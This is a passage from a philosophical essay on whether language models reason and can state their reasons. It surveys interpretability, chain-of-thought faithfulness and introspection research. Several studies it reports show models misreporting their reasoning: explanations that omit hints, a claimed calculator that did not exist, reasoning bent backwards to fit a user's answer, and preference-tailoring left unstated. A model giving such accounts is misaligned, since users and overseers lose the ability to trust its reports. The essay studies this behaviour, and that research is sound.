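Suppose a model's answer to a question is that all prime numbers are odd. The user asks, "What about 2?" Its next answer is that the claim was false, because 2 is prime and even, but that all primes greater than 2 are odd. A single relevant fact changed the answer, without a long series of examples or a reward. By the standard of the lutefisk example, this should not happen if the transition is an association.

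In reply, Gottlieb and colleagues accept that a user's message can contain a good reason for changing an answer, but argue that the change is rational only if that reason is the one that moves the model. Philosophers disagree about whether such a motivating reason is a belief, the content of a belief or a fact, but on all three views the thinker must believe something to act on it. If a model has beliefs, they argue, its weights encode them. A conversation does not change the weights, so it cannot give the model a new belief, and the user's message cannot be the model's reason.

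The weak point is the claim that a new belief requires new weights. It is plausible for standing beliefs, which a person keeps while asleep. But Gottlieb and colleagues define thoughts to include judgements made at a particular moment. They cite David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for the claim about weights, and that paper also recognises active judgements as a kind of attitude. Such judgements could be temporary activity in the network while it processes the conversation. A woman with severe amnesia, who will remember nothing of the discussion tomorrow, can still see that 2 is a counterexample and change her mind because of it.

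It also matters here whether the thinker is the model or one running instance of it, though Gottlieb and colleagues, who mostly speak of the model, say they hope nothing depends on this. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He credits this entity only with "quasi-beliefs". But if he is right about what it is, the text of the conversation is part of its memory, and it can acquire a quasi-belief while the model's weights stay fixed.

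Some theories of belief do not require any particular kind of storage. These include interpretationism and the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all viable theories of these kinds imply that language agents (AI agents built around a language model) have beliefs. On such a theory, a model that took account of the number 2 in everything it later said about primes would have a new belief for the rest of the conversation. One objection is that some versions of these theories also imply that thermometers have beliefs.

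A mathematical result makes the contrast between weights and context look less important. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied a standard part of a language model, in which a layer called attention combines each token with its context and passes the result to a small network. Let A(x) be what the attention layer produces for a token x without the context, A(C, x) what it produces with the context C, and W the first set of weights in the small network. Then

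W · A(C, x) = (W + ΔW) · A(x), where ΔW = W · (A(C, x) − A(x)) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Supplying the context therefore has the same effect on the output as removing it and changing the weights by ΔW. For example, with single numbers in place of lists of numbers, suppose W is 2, A(x) is 3 and A(C, x) is 4. With the context, the result is 2 × 4 = 8. The formula gives ΔW = 2 × 1 × 3 / 9 = 2/3, so the new weight is 2⅔. Without the context, the result is then 2⅔ × 3, which is also 8.

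If a change of weights could give a model a new belief, a conversation with exactly the same effect on its output presumably could too. But the result does not show that conversations actually give models new beliefs. Dherin and colleagues stress that the computer never calculates the new weights. Their equation also holds for any context, including nonsense, and even for an untrained network with random weights. The required weight change also differs from one token to the next, unlike a single stored belief. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result but leaves the study of models trained on language to future work.

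Gottlieb and colleagues consider a second way chatting might work rationally, by directing the model's attention to a relevant fact. They take an example of irrational attention from Siegel, in which an employer reading job applications notices only certain features because of a conclusion he has drawn from a prejudice. On Siegel's view, attention can be rational or irrational only when an inferred conclusion controls it. To know whether a model's attention meets this condition, we would first need to know whether the model makes inferences, which was the original question.

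This is a good reply to anyone who uses attention to *prove* that models infer, but it does not support A2, the premise that rational considerations cannot change a model's transitions. If we cannot tell whether they do, A2 is unsupported in the case where it most needs support. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that, at best, chatting with models leaves us no better informed about what kind of minds they may have. This conclusion is weaker than A2, which the argument requires.

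None of this shows that the model in the example drew an inference. It may have conceded because people in its training text usually concede when they hear "What about...?" *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test reasoning, argues that a base model can produce a valid conclusion by coincidence, because that conclusion is the most natural way for the text to continue. Base models have had pre-training but no further training to follow instructions or reason correctly. They are therefore poor evidence for or against the claim that language models reason, and the toy model that has read only Chomsky's sentence is an extreme example of a base model.

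A fairer test would vary the challenge. If a model claims that all primes are odd, the user could ask "What about 2?" and, in the same tone, "What about 9?" A model that responds to reasons should give up the claim in response to 2 but not 9, which is odd and not prime and so is no counterexample. It should also withdraw related claims, such as that two different primes always add up to an even number, since 2 + 3 is 5. A model that did this across many unfamiliar subjects would be hard to describe as merely associating. Betz and Richardson argue from experiments with older models, trained on specially designed text, that suitable training produces degrees of belief that a model can revise rationally when it meets new evidence. This gives some support to the idea that a language model could respond to reasons, but not to the claim that today's chatbots do.

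*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) is more sceptical. It assumes that to know something, you must believe it *because of* your evidence. On this view, a pupil who ignores the teacher's explanation and happens to give the right answer does not know it. The paper argues that language models' outputs lack this connection to evidence, because models sometimes act correctly but explain their actions wrongly, or explain correctly but act wrongly. But such a mismatch is weak evidence that the action was not based on reasons. The people who tied Maier's cords together after seeing one of them swing often gave the wrong explanation, though they had still worked out the solution.

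### Following a chain of variables

Gottlieb and colleagues also mention evidence from inside the models. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, inference needs states with parts that rules can operate on. Studies from 2023 and 2024 suggested that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, lack such states. One of these studies found no variable binding, the ability to attach a value to a symbol and look it up later. Algebra depends on this ability, since someone who learns that x = y and y = 4 has to keep track of what each letter stands for.

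A newer experiment shows that a transformer can learn this. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on short programs containing lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q". The network had to give the value of the variable named in the last line, here z, by following a chain of up to four steps and ignoring irrelevant chains.

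At first the model guessed, and got about 12 per cent right. Then it learned to give the number from the program's first or second line, a shortcut that raised its accuracy to 56 per cent. After much more training, it reached over 99.9 per cent on programs it had not seen.

To find out how it did this, Wu and colleagues ran the network on one program and replaced part of its internal activity with the activity from a run on a copy with a different first number. If that part carried the number, the answer should change to match. In most cases, the places where the replacement changed the answer this way followed the chain from the 8 to b to q to z. For some programs with the answer on the first line, though, the network still used its shortcut and moved the number directly to the end.

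This is strong evidence against the claim that transformers cannot bind variables. The network learned only from artificial programs, so the result does not show how often a commercial language model works this way. It also leaves open whether the system as a whole follows the chain or only some part of it does, as with inference in early vision. But it does show that neither the design of transformers nor the way they learn implies that they only associate.

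### Whether the definition of reasoning fits

Højer argues, without discussing minds, that a language model's computations do not fit most definitions of reasoning, which describe it as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. A model is, in effect, a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for what comes next depend only on its current state, which is a context of limited length. The aim of predicting text also does not guarantee logical consistency.

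Højer suggests two ways to measure how far a model falls short of logical reasoning. First, logically irrelevant changes to the input should barely change the output. For example, a model should continue "Tom is a cat, and all cats are mammals" in the same way if the two claims are swapped. Højer checks whether the gap between the two sets of output probabilities stays below some small limit ε. Second, where a rule of logic leads from x to y, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, with δ close to zero. He attributes good results on such measures to regularities in the model's training data, not to logic.

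Calling a model a Markov process does little to support his conclusion. A computer program that proves theorems by applying rules of logic is a Markov process too, since the current contents of the computer's memory determine what it does next. His argument therefore depends mainly on how the model is trained, but we cannot infer from the aim of training what method a network will develop. Højer plans to train small transformers on data whose logical structure he controls, and a similar experiment by Wu and colleagues produced a network with a systematic method.

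People would also do badly on Højer's measures. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose work he cites, showed that people often choose differently when the same options are described in different words. Either people are not reasoning when this happens, or reasoning does not require complete consistency. Højer might reply that people can at least recognise the inconsistency and correct it. In that case, we would need to know whether a model can correct itself, which its consistency on a single set of problems does not show.

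### Simulated reasoning

Self-correction is central to the opposite view. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) discusses models that write a chain of thought. Engineers first train such a model on step-by-step solutions written by people, then reward it for good solutions. In mathematics and programming, another program can often check the answer. The resulting model can try one approach, find a mistake in what it has written and try a different approach.

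Kempt and Lavie reject the term "stochastic parrots" for language models because a model can use what it has written, whereas a parrot gains no information from listening to itself. Bender and colleagues introduced the term in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them.

Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that behaviour alone can be enough for it. Children learn to reason partly by imitating others before they grasp the principles, and adults use many shortcuts they could not justify. Kempt and Lavie concede that language models lack common sense and contact with the world, that their reasoning is brittle, and that one bad step can spoil everything after it.

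Some simulations do what they simulate, and others do not. A computer that simulates someone adding 7 to 49 gets 56, and it seems perverse to deny that it has added, but a simulated storm makes nobody wet. The usual objection is that simulated reasoning, like the storm, is not the real thing. Whether that is right depends on what reasoning requires. If it only requires getting from a problem to its solution by suitable steps, Kempt and Lavie are right. If it also requires a thinker who believes the premises, imitating the steps may not be enough. A pocket calculator solves problems too, and few people would say that it reasons. Kempt and Lavie's definition does not settle the question, because it never says what makes an intellectual capacity a system's own.

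Højer therefore disagrees with Kempt and Lavie less than their titles suggest. He denies that models meet a definition based on logic, while Kempt and Lavie claim that models meet one based on behaviour. Neither paper shows whether a model reaches its conclusions for reasons, in the sense of premise (1).

However, researchers can test Kempt and Lavie's claim that a model solves problems partly by using the steps it has written. If the answer would have been the same whatever those steps contained, a model that seems to be thinking a problem through on the page is not doing so, even in their undemanding sense.

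## What the stated reasoning of AI systems shows

Premise (3) of the four-line argument is that a particular system cannot state its reasons in order. A language model asked for its reasons nearly always gives an orderly reply, so whether (3) is true of it depends on what the reply must contain. The requirement could be working steps that the model uses to reach its conclusion, a correct process report, or only a justification. A model can do well by one standard and badly by another.

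### Why written steps help

A language model's network has a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before, so it can perform only a limited number of operations that depend on one another while computing a single token. Suppose someone makes a thousand swaps among five cups and calls out each one. The obvious way to find where each cup ends up is to apply the swaps in order, which takes far more successive operations than the network has layers.

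*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains how writing out steps gets round this limit. Each token the model writes goes back into the first layer, so a model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap can start the next swap from that order. With T written steps, it can perform about T operations in sequence, however few layers it has. If some widely believed conjectures in the theory of computation are true, such a model can solve problems it could not solve without writing steps, at least when the problems are long.

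According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a model gains little if the number of reasoning steps it writes grows only with the logarithm of the question's length (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens), but much more if the number grows in proportion to the length. These results describe what a network could do with the right weights, which training may not find. But they explain how a chain of thought can supply working steps.

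Recent models can also do a lot without writing out their reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 98.5 per cent of four-digit multiplications right with no written working, which very few people could do. It got all of them right when the researchers added filler, a string of counting numbers unrelated to the problem. Filler contains no intermediate results, but it gives the network more places in the text at which to compute.

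Results differ on how much filler helps. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a finding by Ryan Greenblatt that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18 to 34 per cent on questions that require three linked facts. *Think Fast* (2026) found practically no effect across a wide set of tests, although repeating the question helped some models a little. The kind of task may explain the difference, since the clearest gains come from arithmetic and questions that link facts.

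Redwood Research concludes in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning that models write down. Its measure is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. For models working without written reasoning, this time has grown about half as fast as another group found for software tasks with written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two trends come from different tasks and some of Redwood's questions test recall.

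Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it writes no steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable stand-in for the model. The stand-in's parts, called features, respond to recognisable things such as Texas or capital cities. The researchers traced which features activated which others, then checked their findings by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

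One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The researchers found features for Texas between the features for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The original answer therefore depended on an intermediate result that the model had not written down, although the model also partly used a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. If it had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, the explanation would have been both a justification and a fair process report.

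### Steps that the answer does not need

A model can also write steps that it doesn't use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a model calculating the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The model writes that the longest side is 16, but then adds the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change, and gets the correct perimeter of 30. Using 16 would have given 33, so the 16 was not a step in the calculation, although it looked like one.

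*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews other signs of this. Some researchers have found that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer, and they call such text "performative". Others have found that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem. The theory of written steps gives good reason to expect this, because a model that cannot reach the answer in one pass has to write down its intermediate results. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how a model solved a hard problem than an easy one. For the same reason, a chain that was good evidence for one model may be poor evidence for a stronger model that no longer needs it.

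### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used parallel routes. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for a total near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a total ending in 5, much as a person knows by heart that 6 + 9 is 15. The model answered 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

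The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the sum again within this longer conversation and found the same routes as before.

The reply is a good justification, since anyone who follows it will get 95. As a process report, it is mostly wrong. The network did combine the last digits, but the reply leaves out the rough estimate and describes carrying instead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do sums as training adjusted the network to produce right answers. Nothing in this training made the model's explanations match its method. Nisbett and Wilson explained people's mistakes in a similar way.

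The evidence for the parallel routes is good but indirect, because the stand-in only partly captures the original model. The researchers say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. But they also found the same feature for 6 + 9 active when the model was completing a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature does the arithmetic.

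Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by a method like moving round a clock face. This method is very different from carrying the 1 and resembles the circular method of the network that Nanda and colleagues trained.

In the addition example, the explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in which the model wrote its reasoning first. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it did work out the square root of 64. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. In one of these, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the trace suggested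 that it was guessing.

In the remaining case, a user told the model that the final answer was 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach it. In the square-root problem, the model found the right root whatever they suggested. The false cosine was a working step in a limited sense, because the model then multiplied 0.8 by 5. But 0.8 appeared in the text as the result of a calculation, when the model had chosen it to fit the user's answer.

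### Planting a hint

Tracing a network takes a lot of work for each prompt, so most researchers use an easier test. They add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then picked that position even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

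Those models are now old, and they had no training in writing long chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models that did. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked only at cases in which the hint changed the answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

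Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions, and all the hints for each question pointed to the same wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and in another, the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Other hints placed it in a hidden answer key, presented it as what an automated grader expected, or presented it as coming from a stolen key. Models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. As a check, Young also searched the chains for telltale phrases and gave unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

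| Model | Acknowledged the hint, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement (%) | By phrase search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90 | 98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85 | 95 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81 | 72 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 95 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68 | 99 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63 | 75 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61 | 67 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57 | 80 |
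| QwQ-32B | 56 | 67 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40 | 37 |

These rates are mostly far higher than those from 2025, but they do not show that models now disclose more of what influences their answers. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39 per cent in the 2025 study and 75 per cent in Young's. Young attributes the difference to his blunter hints, a broader definition of acknowledging a hint, and possible updates to the model. The two ways of judging acknowledgement also gave rates 31 points apart for Qwen3.5-27B. The safer conclusion is that a model's stated reasoning often mentions what changed its answer and often does not, and that the rate depends a good deal on the model and the hint. Larger models did not acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

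Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79 per cent of cases, the professor's opinion in 54 per cent, and their own supposed earlier answer in only 36 per cent. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logical puzzles, mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. This may be because a misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working, and the model can write about that conflict.

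In a rough keyword search, Young also found mentions of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers that users read. For GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93 per cent of the chains and in none of the answers. This model seems able to state what influenced it, because it usually did so in its chain of thought, but someone who asks it for an explanation and reads only the answer will still be misled.

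Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, used a more natural kind of hint. In one of their scenarios, a county board must vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the context reveals the user's political leanings. It may state them in a summary or include only emails that suggest them, and this text may appear in the user's message or in the results a software tool returns to the model. When an answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, rather than just mentioning the preference.

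All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool. The second comparison only moved the same wording to a different place in the context, yet the rate fell by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and by 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models probably understood the text, since the 11 that took a separate test identified the preference more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers counted only questions on which the model had taken no firm side without the cue, so the preference probably affected most of the answers, though this does not prove that it affected each one.

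### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as false ones. A network performs a huge number of operations at once, so any text about its computation has to leave most of them out. A chain that omits the hint may still report other things that affected the answer. To check this, they replaced each chain that had failed the hint test with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of their settings, and in about 60 per cent in one. In those cases, the chain had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

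Barez and colleagues also do not require every detail, only that a faithful explanation include all the critical causes of an answer and correctly describe how they are related. A hint that changed the answer seems critical by that standard. But premise (2) concerns a thinker's *reasons*, and a cause such as the position of the stockings is not necessarily a reason. A model that favours the first option in a list may be like the shoppers. If so, its failure to mention the option's position is weak evidence about whether it can state its reasons.

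A professor's opinion is different because it is evidence. A model that changes its answer because an expert disagrees, and then writes only about chemistry, has left out its reason. But the professor's opinion might instead bring to mind considerations that favour the suggested answer, and the model might be responding to those. Zaman and Srivastava found some support for this, since part of the effect of unmentioned hints came through the chain of thought. Counting how often models mention a hint cannot distinguish these cases.

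Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model that omits a hint could have mentioned it. They had each model answer the same question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would acknowledge the hint. If c of n recorded chains do so, this chance for a single question is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k chains from n. With 16 chains and the professor's hint, the average was close to 0.9 for one small model, Gemma-3-4b, and below 0.5 for two others. For hints in the question's formatting or in visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

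The figure of 0.9 shows that Gemma-3-4b can acknowledge the professor's influence, but is compatible with its seldom doing so. If each chain had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, about 90 per cent of sets of 16 would contain at least one that did. Even an occasional success matters for premise (3), which says that a system *cannot* state its reasons. But someone reading a single explanation needs to know how often such explanations are right.

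Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for them in ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and defends it with different reasoning each time. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. At least one answer is wrong, and it looks as if the model settled on "yes" first and found an argument afterwards. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did this less often than others, but still did it.

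### Proofs that a computer can check

If premise (3) is about justification, it is much harder to defend for the best current systems. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an AI system generated the mathematical arguments, and people helped write the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes a Lean proof in small steps, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved.

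A proof of this kind meets a stricter standard of step-by-step justification than almost anything people say to defend their beliefs. Some doubt remains, because somebody still has to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. OpenAI's staff helped with the write-up, so the published documents do not show exactly how much the system could have produced alone. But the company credits the system with the arguments that justify the results.

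A proof can be sound without showing how anyone found it. In a first calculus course, for example, a proof may open with "let δ be ε/3", a choice that seems to come from nowhere. The author usually worked backwards from the last line, found that a third of ε was small enough, and then put the choice at the top. The proof presents claims in the order in which they support each other, which may be the reverse of the order in which the author thought of them.

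OpenAI kept the two kinds of explanation apart in its release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that each solution comes with a Lean certificate and "a model's narration of its thinking process". Lean can check the certificate but not the narration. A narration could describe a direct path to the proof when the system had tried fifty approaches, and the proof would be just as valid. To test the narration, one would have to compare it with the text the system produced while searching, or alter that text and see what changed.

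The proofs count against the claim that such a system cannot give reasons for its conclusions. They do not show that the system believed the premises or understood what it had proved. They also do not satisfy premise (2) if it requires the reasons that actually led to the conclusion. They come closer to meeting Brandom's standard, but that standard also requires the thinker to respond to challenges.

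### Whether models can look inward

A model's reports about its own reasoning would be more trustworthy if the model had some access to its internal states. Jack Lindsey tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded how a model's internal activity differed between reading text in capital letters and reading ordinary text. He then added this difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In successful trials, the model replied that it did and that the thought was related to loudness or shouting.

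The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded in only about a fifth of trials, even when Lindsey planted the concept at the most effective strength and layer. But the successes are hard to explain as imitation of human writing. The model mentioned the concept before the concept had affected anything it had written, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own words or from the rest of the conversation.

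Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to giving reasons. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said that it was an accident. When he had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up an explanation for it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activity as well as on the text. Yet its explanation could still be false, like those of the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph that they had rejected.

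Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about the weights behind their choices, much as Morris and colleagues did with people. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as two flats, using randomly generated weights for features like size or ceiling height. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights. In new conversations, the models' reports of how much each feature mattered still matched the real weights better than chance. Training the models to give such reports made the reports more accurate, even for choices this training had not covered.

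These models could not have gotten the weights from the text in front of them, since a new conversation contained none of the earlier choices. It is less clear that they observed themselves choosing. Training might have given a model both a tendency to prefer high ceilings and a separate, stored description of itself as preferring them. The description would then be true, but it would not come from access to the process of choosing. Similarly, a person can know that she is impatient because she has learned it about herself, without noticing her impatience at the time.

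In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that language models do not introspect at all. Her main example is a test by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, who asked a model to estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The model wrote a short text and, from its style, often judged correctly whether the temperature was high or low. Comsa and Shanahan considered this a modest case of introspection because the temperature had caused the style on which the model based its judgment.

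Zakharova replies that anyone could do the same with someone else's text. Suppose you write a paragraph about elephants and later decide, from its muddled sentences, that its author must have been anxious. You may be right, but a stranger could have learned it the same way. She connects this with a feature that many philosophers ascribe to introspection. If you feel hungry, you can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. But when a model judges a temperature from text, it is always an open question whether the text is its own.

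This objection to the temperature test is convincing, but it is weaker against Lindsey's experiment with planted concepts, because the model's evidence there was not in any text another reader could have used. The model may still only be reporting that a certain pattern is present, without representing the concept as *its own* thought. Lindsey's question mentioned an injected thought, so the model's use of "I" in its reply is weak evidence that it regards the thought as its own.

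Zakharova also argues that introspection takes time and so requires a subject that persists through it, while only the record of the conversation connects one moment of a language model with the next. She draws on Derek Parfit's view that a person continues to exist through the right kind of links between memories, beliefs and desires, and on Jonathan Birch's argument that chatbots lack such links. She accepts that a critic might say a subject could exist only for a moment and introspect during it. That is a serious possibility, since someone with no lasting memory could still tell you that she is hungry.

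Zakharova's remaining argument is against François Kammerer and Keith Frankish's definition of introspection, under which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She compares this to a heating system whose thermostats monitor each room, adjust the temperature and send reports to the owner's phone. Nobody thinks such a system introspects. Kammerer and Frankish can answer that a room's temperature is not a mental state. Zakharova replies that the mechanism could be exactly the same whether it tracks temperatures or mental states, so their definition does not explain what is special about introspection.

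Even if Zakharova is right, her arguments give little support to premise (3). A system that reliably reported what had led to its answers would be stating their causes, whether or not we called its method introspection. Her doubt about a persisting subject is more relevant to premise (1), because if there is no subject, the causes are not anyone's reasons. Experiments by Lindsey and by Plunkett and colleagues suggest that some models have limited and unreliable access to some of their internal states. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not have such access to how it added 36 and 59.

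### A chess program that cannot explain itself

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, has no language. It learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules, and became far stronger than any human player. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves, while a search procedure tries out sequences of moves. Premise (3) is true of AlphaZero on any reading that requires words.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to find out whether AlphaZero had anything to explain. They compared the network's internal activity along lines of play it preferred with its activity along lines it rejected, and looked for patterns that separated the two. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept, and kept it only if another network could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human games.

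They then tested some of these concepts on four leading grandmasters. Each player first tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and finally tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. With so few players, practice or luck could account for some of the improvement, though the players had already spent most of their lives studying chess.

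The experiment is evidence that AlphaZero's good moves depend on patterns general enough for a person to learn and apply elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that AlphaZero thinks, since a sailor can also learn general lessons from the tides, which have no concepts. However, Schut and colleagues found their patterns in the network that chooses AlphaZero's moves, whereas nothing in the sea represents what the sailor learns. AlphaZero's failure to explain its moves is therefore not enough to show that it has no reasons for them. The grandmasters did not have to put the concepts into words either, since they were tested on whether they found the move.

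## Whether the same criteria can be applied fairly to people and machines

Few people would say that a grandmaster had not been thinking because she could not explain a move. AlphaZero cannot explain its moves either, and many people would treat that as a sign that it does not think. According to the argument from equal treatment, they need a reason for judging the two differently:

(E1) People often cannot explain how they reached a conclusion, and we do not deny on that ground alone that they were thinking.

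(E2) We should judge machines by the same standard as people unless some relevant difference justifies another standard.

(E3) No difference between people and machines makes an inability to explain decisive for machines alone.

So we should not deny that a machine thinks on the sole ground that it cannot explain its reasoning.

This conclusion leaves open whether any machine thinks. E1 is hard to deny given the people who tied Maier's cords together, and most critics of AI would accept E2, so the dispute is mainly about E3.

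Cappelen and Dever defend a similar argument in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They point out that children give irrelevant answers, make things up and refuse to defend what they say, yet nobody doubts that children have thoughts. They also imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans have no minds because we cannot recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

Critics can object that we have other grounds for believing that children think, since their brains are like ours and they grow into adults who can explain themselves. We know nothing comparable about a machine. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that machines have minds because children do. But it relies on the lack of other evidence for thought in machines, and the machine's inability to explain itself adds little to the argument.

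It also matters whether the critic is talking about what thinking is or how to detect it. What makes a metal gold is the same everywhere, but a yellow gleam is better evidence of gold in a jeweller's window than in a stream full of pyrite. Premise (2) is about what reaching a conclusion for reasons requires, so anyone who accepts it for machines must accept it for people too. But an explanation can be stronger evidence of thought from one than from the other.

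### Turing on fair play

Turing asked for equal treatment of machines and people before any machine could hold a conversation. KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* quotes his February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, where he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" and that "fair play must be given to the machine". According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on February 20th*, he argued that machines, like mathematicians, need training before anyone tests their IQ. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he called it unfair to expect a machine "straight from the factory" to compete with a university graduate, whom other people have taught and influenced for twenty years or more.

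Turing asked people to make allowances for a machine's mistakes and lack of education. Language models hardly need the second allowance, since their training data contain more textbooks and worked solutions than any graduate could read. They raise the opposite worry, that they have been trained on so many human explanations that their own are weak evidence of whether they think.

In 1950 Turing considered the objection that his imitation game was too hard on machines, because a machine might think very differently from people and so play badly. Similarly, a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing called the objection very strong, but said it need not trouble us if a machine can still play the game well.

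In one of Turing's sample exchanges, a player asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. If Turing intended the mistake, a machine would do well in his game partly by hiding how good it was at arithmetic.

Requiring explanations can also count against a machine that works differently from people. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1. It had actually used parallel routes, one estimating the sum and another finding the last digit. An accurate report would have sounded stranger, and a judge who expected the school method might have taken it as a sign that the model did not understand addition.

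### Comparing machines with an idealised person

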